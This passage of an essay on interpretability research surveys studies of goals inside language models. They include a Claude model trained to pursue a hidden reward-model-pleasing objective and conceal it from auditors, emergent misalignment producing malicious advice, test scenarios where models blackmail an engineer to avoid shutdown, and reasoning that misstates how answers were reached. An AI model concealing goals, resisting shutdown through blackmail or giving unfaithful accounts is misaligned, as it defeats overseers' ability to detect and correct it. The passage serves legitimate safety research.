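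Changing the goal was much harder than reading it. The team moved the goal or the model's position in small grids, then patched activations from one version of a grid into the other. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together did change it, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens that described the grid or to the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so this doesn't isolate a stored goal.

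The maze network's cheese channels were far easier to edit, but such edits change only where a network locates its goal. A model instructed to avoid the goal square would presumably also represent the square's position.

### Training a model to please a flawed judge

A goal that comes from training has to be somewhere in the weights, since it doesn't come from a prompt. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a Claude model to have such a goal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies as a human judge might. Reward models have flaws that a chatbot may learn to exploit.

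The team first trained the model on invented documents about a study of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour odd features in replies, such as chocolate in recipes. The team then used example replies and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit some of these supposed biases, leaving the others out of this training. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so that it would keep its motives secret.

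The model also came to exploit the omitted biases. One of these favors poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Nobody rewarded the model for writing such verses, but it wrote them more often as it trained on other biases. It also exploited new biases that it knew only from a prompt. Separate rules for each bias can't easily explain this. The model seems to have learned a broad disposition to do what reward models score highly, and to apply it using whatever it knows about them.

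Four teams that did not know about this training then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose the problem, and examined sparse autoencoder features. They had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts. Their success shows that people can uncover a hidden goal, but it does not show that examining activations is enough, because these teams could also find the documents that described the biases.

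AI systems can now do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that uncovered a hidden goal in the same challenge, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator then confirmed this.

Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours. An auditing agent was best at finding these behaviours when it used tools that generate varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but less. The behaviours were easier to expose in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations.

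### A goal and a habit in the same model

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how a hidden goal of this kind works. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku similar training and found a feature for the invented biases. In ordinary documents, the feature was active almost only on text about the biases or the study that supposedly found them. In short chats, it was active in all 100 they tested, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the chat format. The training had apparently attached the idea of these biases to the model's assistant persona.

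The team then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Did training reward it directly? | Normal result | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Adds advice to call 911 after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Adds advice to vote after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

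The last row has a more complicated explanation. In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Features for herbs and other recipe ingredients promoted it more strongly, without involving the bias features. Rewarding the model for adding chocolate had therefore created a direct link from recipe ingredients to chocolate, alongside the general disposition. Training never rewarded the poem and 911 behaviours, so it had less opportunity to build shortcuts for them.

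The bias features are closer to a general objective than a task vector or a planned rhyme is, because they remain active when the user's request changes and influence replies on unrelated subjects. But they represent facts about reward models, and the team didn't find a separate standard such as "get a high score". The model might simply have learned that its character has every quirk on a certain list, including any that a prompt adds.

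An experiment could separate these explanations by convincing the model that reward models now penalise chocolate. If the model aims for a high score, it should stop adding chocolate, except where the habit persists. If it only displays the listed quirks, its behaviour should change little. Suppressing the features can't distinguish the explanations, because it removes a behaviour without giving the model a new goal.

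### Would a natural goal be as easy to find?

Models with implanted goals may be unusually easy to examine. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one kind. Some had learned false facts about a subject such as baking, and others had learned to give bad advice or hide a secret word.

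The team ran each model and its original version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each position, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

δ often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words most closely associated with δ included "stocks" and "investments". When the team added δ to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

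An AI agent given this information and five prompts per model identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The grading was fairly lenient, since an agent passed if it named the subject of the bad advice. When the grading required more detail, the rates were 30% with the information and 1% without it.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by making words about baking more likely whatever the input. When the researchers undid this change in the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, although some models then learned the false facts less well.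 With equal amounts of ordinary and fine-tuning text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5.

The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic tests for interpretability methods. Marks and colleagues' model wasn't among the 33, but it also learned from many documents about one invented subject. A goal that developed gradually during long and varied training might be much harder to find. Even the clearest traces mostly revealed the subject of the training rather than the model's goal.

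### Characters that spread bad behaviour

Some narrow training changes a model's behaviour far beyond the subject it was trained on. Jan Betley's group found in 2025 that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

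The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The ten with the strongest effects included several for sarcasm. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

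Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, when it first trains on text. A villain is likely to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character is one way to fit the new examples, but it also strengthens the villain's other behaviour.

A reinforcement learning experiment supports this account. The team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, so the model received a score for each attempt but no villainous text to copy. It also became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The scores probably contained too little information to teach the model a whole character, which suggests that the character was there before this training.

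Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

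These features affect behaviour on many subjects, but they don't amount to a single objective. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but doesn't increase its factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features does. Different kinds of bad advice activate different mixtures of features. A character seems to be a collection of tendencies, which fits the evidence that Gemma's preference vector follows the persona in the prompt.

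Looking inside the model did give an earlier warning than testing its behaviour. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. However, Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and they compared models before and after a short training run. They call this a relatively straightforward case.

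### When does good behaviour spread?

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as easily. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several kinds of training on fictional dilemmas in which Claude could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests before the extra training:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
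|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only commented on it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best results on a broader set of automated audits, where training on near-copies of the test did not help.

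The effect of the extra training depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. Claude had rewritten its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

Some of the good behaviour was tied to the Claude character rather than the whole network. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The team therefore trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, aiming to make it predict better behaviour from AIs in general. This training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

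Such successes are not typical. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Whether training creates a broad disposition or a narrow habit seems to depend on which change fits the examples most easily, given what the model already knows. A model can fit examples of bad advice by imitating a villain, which it already knows how to do. Thousands of similar stories in which an AI behaves well also fit a narrower rule, such as ignoring the suspicious option and continuing the assigned task, and many replies in the least effective training set did roughly that. A model can't explain why blackmail is wrong by following this rule alone, so training on explanations pushes it towards something broader. Frequent rewards for one recognisable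 action, such as adding chocolate, favour a shortcut even in a model that has a broader disposition. This account remains a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, because it combines separate experiments and Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour.

Some training causes misbehavior beyond the trained task without causing broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active.

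A broad disposition isn't necessarily durable. After GPT-4o had learned to give misaligned answers from training on insecure code, further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced those answers to 0.1%. Training instead on 120 examples of good health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced them to 0.5%. The health advice almost eliminated the misaligned answers but left more of the original coding habit, since the model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

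## What can these findings not show?

Looking inside a model doesn't always settle how it chooses its outputs. Several explanations may fit the same measurements, and an intervention may produce an effect that never occurs when the model runs normally.

### Two readings of one network

XOR is a logic function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A tiny network can compute it with two hidden units, if its output is half the difference between them, ignoring the sign:

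| a | b | Unit 1 (1 + a − b) | Unit 2 (1 + b − a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher calls a unit "on" only when its value is 2. Unit 1 then detects "a but not b", unit 2 detects "b but not a", and the network outputs 1 if either unit is on. Another researcher calls a unit on when its value is 1 or 2. Unit 1 is then off only when a is 0 and b is 1, unit 2 is off only when a is 1 and b is 0, and the network outputs 1 unless both units are on. These are different algorithms, but each correctly describes every step for all four inputs.

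Patching helps in this case. If the researchers copy unit 1's value from the inputs 1 and 0 into a run on 0 and 1, both units equal 2 and the network outputs 0, but the first description predicts 1. The opposite swap sets both units to 0. The network again outputs 0, but the second description predicts 1. The researchers would learn that neither description is quite right, because each unit has three meaningful values.

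In other networks, patching doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to patching exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

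Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic functions at once lowered the number, up to about four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them.

The circuits in this experiment only had to reproduce the network's output, which is a fairly easy test. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from their name circuit and the full GPT-2 model, and checked how each responded. Méloux and colleagues think stricter criteria like this are promising, but they doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough.

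Some of the competing circuits may also be real. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often contain backup paths for the same function, any of which can produce the result. GPT-2's backup name movers are an example. Two circuits can therefore both correctly describe what the model is able to do.

Two descriptions of a model's computation can disagree while fitting the same data, and how much this matters depends on the question. If changing a goal represented in a model made it pursue the new goal competently on many new tasks, the model would be retargetable however researchers described its logic gates. But the disagreement matters for whether Llama's arithmetic neurons are separate rules or parts of one algorithm, because both descriptions could fit the same data.

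### A translation that does the computing

To test a candidate algorithm, researchers need a map that translates a network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If the map is powerful enough, it can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

Suppose a network stores a and b in its hidden layer and computes XOR in one final step, without ever computing the variable "a and b are both 1". A flexible map could still appear to find this variable by reading a and b from the activations and computing the variable itself. When researchers replace the variable with its value from another input, the map can produce whichever hidden state makes the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. The algorithm therefore passes the test even though the network doesn't use it.

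Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map exists for any network that solves a task and almost any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that some hidden state can produce each output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

They also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With complex nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

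The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps. The linear maps in this work can only rotate the activations, so most of the computation has to come from the network. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's improvement. Testing on new data also helps. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

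Linear maps can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself did, so even linear maps may learn part of the answer.

Most of the interventions in earlier sections avoid this problem because they copy a component's whole output or add a fixed vector. Nonlinear probes are more vulnerable to it. Arghal and colleagues' probe may have computed part of the grid map itself instead of reading all of it from GPT-OSS-20B. The same concern applied to the first Othello probes, which were also nonlinear, until linear probes confirmed their results.

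### Can a patch create the mechanism it finds?

Patching along a single direction can mislead even when the map is linear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number. It stores the input x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 has no effect, and unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

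For an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run. This happens because unit 1 differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to unit 2.

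The team found a similar case in GPT-2's name circuit. They used distributed alignment search, or DAS, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. They applied it to an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the learned direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. When the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

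The developers of DAS disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to unit 3 in the toy network, which everyone accepts as the real pathway. When the part of its direction that can't affect the output is removed, patching raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check would reject the real pathway too. They also pointed out that the learned MLP direction changed GPT-2's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the change in logits is more informative, because several components often share a signal and none of them could reverse it alone.

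The two sides agree on most of the calculations but disagree about what an explanation is for. Researchers can use a dormant pathway to control a model, but not to learn whether it pursues a goal, because a patch through that pathway might introduce a target the model never had.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general check, comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network they add up exactly. Patching the whole hidden state raises the output by 4, and so does patching unit 3 alone. The misleading direction also raises it by 4, and the one remaining perpendicular direction lowers it by 4. A part can therefore have as large an effect as the whole, or a larger one, because another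 part normally cancels it.

This is common in practice. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In language models, DAS directions also had effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. The usual training objective rewards a direction for making the new answer as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

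A direction can be real even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Makelov and colleagues found another direction for the name task in GPT-2's residual stream. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Other experiments supported the direction's role, and removing the part that couldn't affect later layers barely weakened its effect. The direction seems to be real, but the training used to find it may have exaggerated its effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix passes the comparison, because patching it had a slightly smaller effect than patching the real activations.

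### Pushing a model outside its normal range

Steering raises a similar problem when the added vector is very large. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment that held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to generate its answers. The experiment shows that the feature can affect answers, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes at the much lower activations of ordinary use.

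Removing a direction is a useful test alongside adding it. For example, steering with Gemma's preference vector could reverse nearly any choice, but removing the vector had little effect.

Strong steering can still reveal differences between features that look alike. Goel and colleagues tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which an AI could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one feature made it blackmail the person, but strengthening any of the others did not. Strong steering in just any direction is therefore not enough to cause blackmail, although this doesn't show that the feature would ever become so active without steering.

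### What the tools leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what an attention head copied but not why it attended to that token. In the sequence "plum gate frog plum", a graph would trace the prediction "gate" back to the earlier "gate". It would not show the match between the two occurrences of "plum", which is the key step in the induction algorithm. If a model compared several options and then attended to the best one, the comparison could also be missing from the graph.

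The graphs normally show only active features, so an objective that worked by keeping certain features inactive would be hard to see. They also include error terms that nobody can interpret. These terms are specific to one prompt, as Hanna and Ameisen note, so a graph doesn't describe what the model would do in general.

Researchers are working on the attention problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 that was trained further so that most of its attention connections became unnecessary. Explaining 90% of the influence between features took about one-sixteenth as many pairs of token positions in this version as in the ordinary model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method for tracing which signals cause a head to attend to a particular token.

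Some circuits may also be too large for people to understand. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit with 347 components and 8,923 connections in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Even at that size, the circuit omits attention and leaves 15 to 20% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained.

Lindsey and colleagues got informative graphs for only about a quarter of prompts, and they call their published examples existence proofs from a biased sample. They also warn that failing to find a problem with these methods would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Failing to find search is likewise only weak evidence that a model doesn't search. Suppose, for illustration, that the methods would detect internal search in a quarter of the models that have it and would never report it by mistake. Someone who starts 50% confident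 that a model searches should still be about 43% confident after the methods find nothing. Testing more prompts helps less than it might seem to, because a method that ignores how attention forms will miss the same kind of mechanism each time.

Finding a heuristic is also weak evidence that a model contains nothing else. Lindsey and colleagues saw several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. For example, a researcher who found only Claude 3.5 Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin would have wrongly concluded that the model took no intermediate step.

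These methods may also make models look more fragmented than they are. Transcoders tend to split a general concept into several specific features, so two features that look separate can belong to one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generality they measure as a lower bound. Rough labels can instead make a mechanism seem simpler than it is, because a label such as "Texas" may cover a group of features with different functions.

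### How much carries over to the models of late 2026?

Most models in these studies are small or old. Many have fewer than 30 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the most detailed graphs, came out in October 2024. A circuit for rhymes or two-digit sums doesn't explain how the leading models of late 2026 prove major theorems and work for hours on a single task.

Evidence that a mechanism exists carries over best to other models. If training produced planned rhymes, shared arithmetic circuits and look-ahead in these networks, then such mechanisms are possible, and I see no obvious reason why larger networks couldn't learn them. The warnings about methods also carry over, and limits that follow from the architecture, such as the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, apply to any transformer.

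Negative results and rates carry over to other models much less well. For example, a study of only the small Qwen-3 models would have missed the largest model's ability to choose "an". There is some evidence that models develop more general parts as they grow. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller, less capable model. But trends across model sizes are an uncertain guide, as the rhyming experiments with Gemma and Llama showed.

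A model's success at a task doesn't show how the model does it. A model that proves a new theorem can't have memorised that proof, so it isn't simply looking up a stored answer. But it might still apply learned heuristics at each step and combine them through long written reasoning.

### Simple steps and long procedures

XOR shows how writing can make up for a limited forward pass. Consider a rule that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. No single rule of this kind can compute XOR. Two of them can, if the first writes down an intermediate result for the second to read:

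1. Write c = 1 if a + b is at least 1.5, and c = 0 otherwise.
2. Write 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

For the inputs 1 and 1, c is 1 and the second total is 0, so the answer is correctly 0. Repeating the two steps along a string of digits of any length also shows whether the string contains an odd number of 1s. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the running answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd.

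*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even a linear next-token predictor can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, as long as it trains on text that spells out the intermediate steps. Because the proof covers only what is possible with suitable training text, it doesn't show which procedures language models actually learn.

Researchers could describe every forward pass correctly as a set of simple rules and still miss a general procedure. When a model writes out a search, for example, the comparison between candidates might exist only in the text.

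A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but it isn't always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation but had made up an intermediate value by working backwards from the answer it was supposed to reach.

Researchers can measure a written sentence's influence by resampling: they have the model continue many times from the same point, with and without the sentence, and compare the results. *Thought Anchors* (2025) did this for two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion weights. It concluded that sentences organising the work at a high level shape the rest of the reasoning more than sentences carrying out individual calculations.

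*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied resampling to scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail. The model's sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether it did so. A model can therefore write down a motive that hardly influences its action, and someone reading a single transcript could easily mistake that motive for the model's goal. The paper also found that inserting sentences written by someone else had small and unstable effects on the model's decisions, compared with selecting sentences the model had produced itself. Insertion has a similar problem to strong steering, since both put the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself.

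Other studies look at the activations of reasoning models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. This fits the earlier finding that a direction for backtracking exists before such training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds attribution graphs of only the differences between a reasoning model and its base version, so it doesn't have to explain everything they share. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in attribution graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones.

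These studies explain particular behaviours in particular models. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds many such results but no theory that predicts how a reasoning model will behave.

Long reasoning also makes it harder to test whether a model is retargetable. If a model has written down its aim, changing the aim's representation in one forward pass may have little effect, because the model can read the written aim again at the next token. Deleting the written aim may not be enough either, because the model may write it again, as Macar and colleagues point out.
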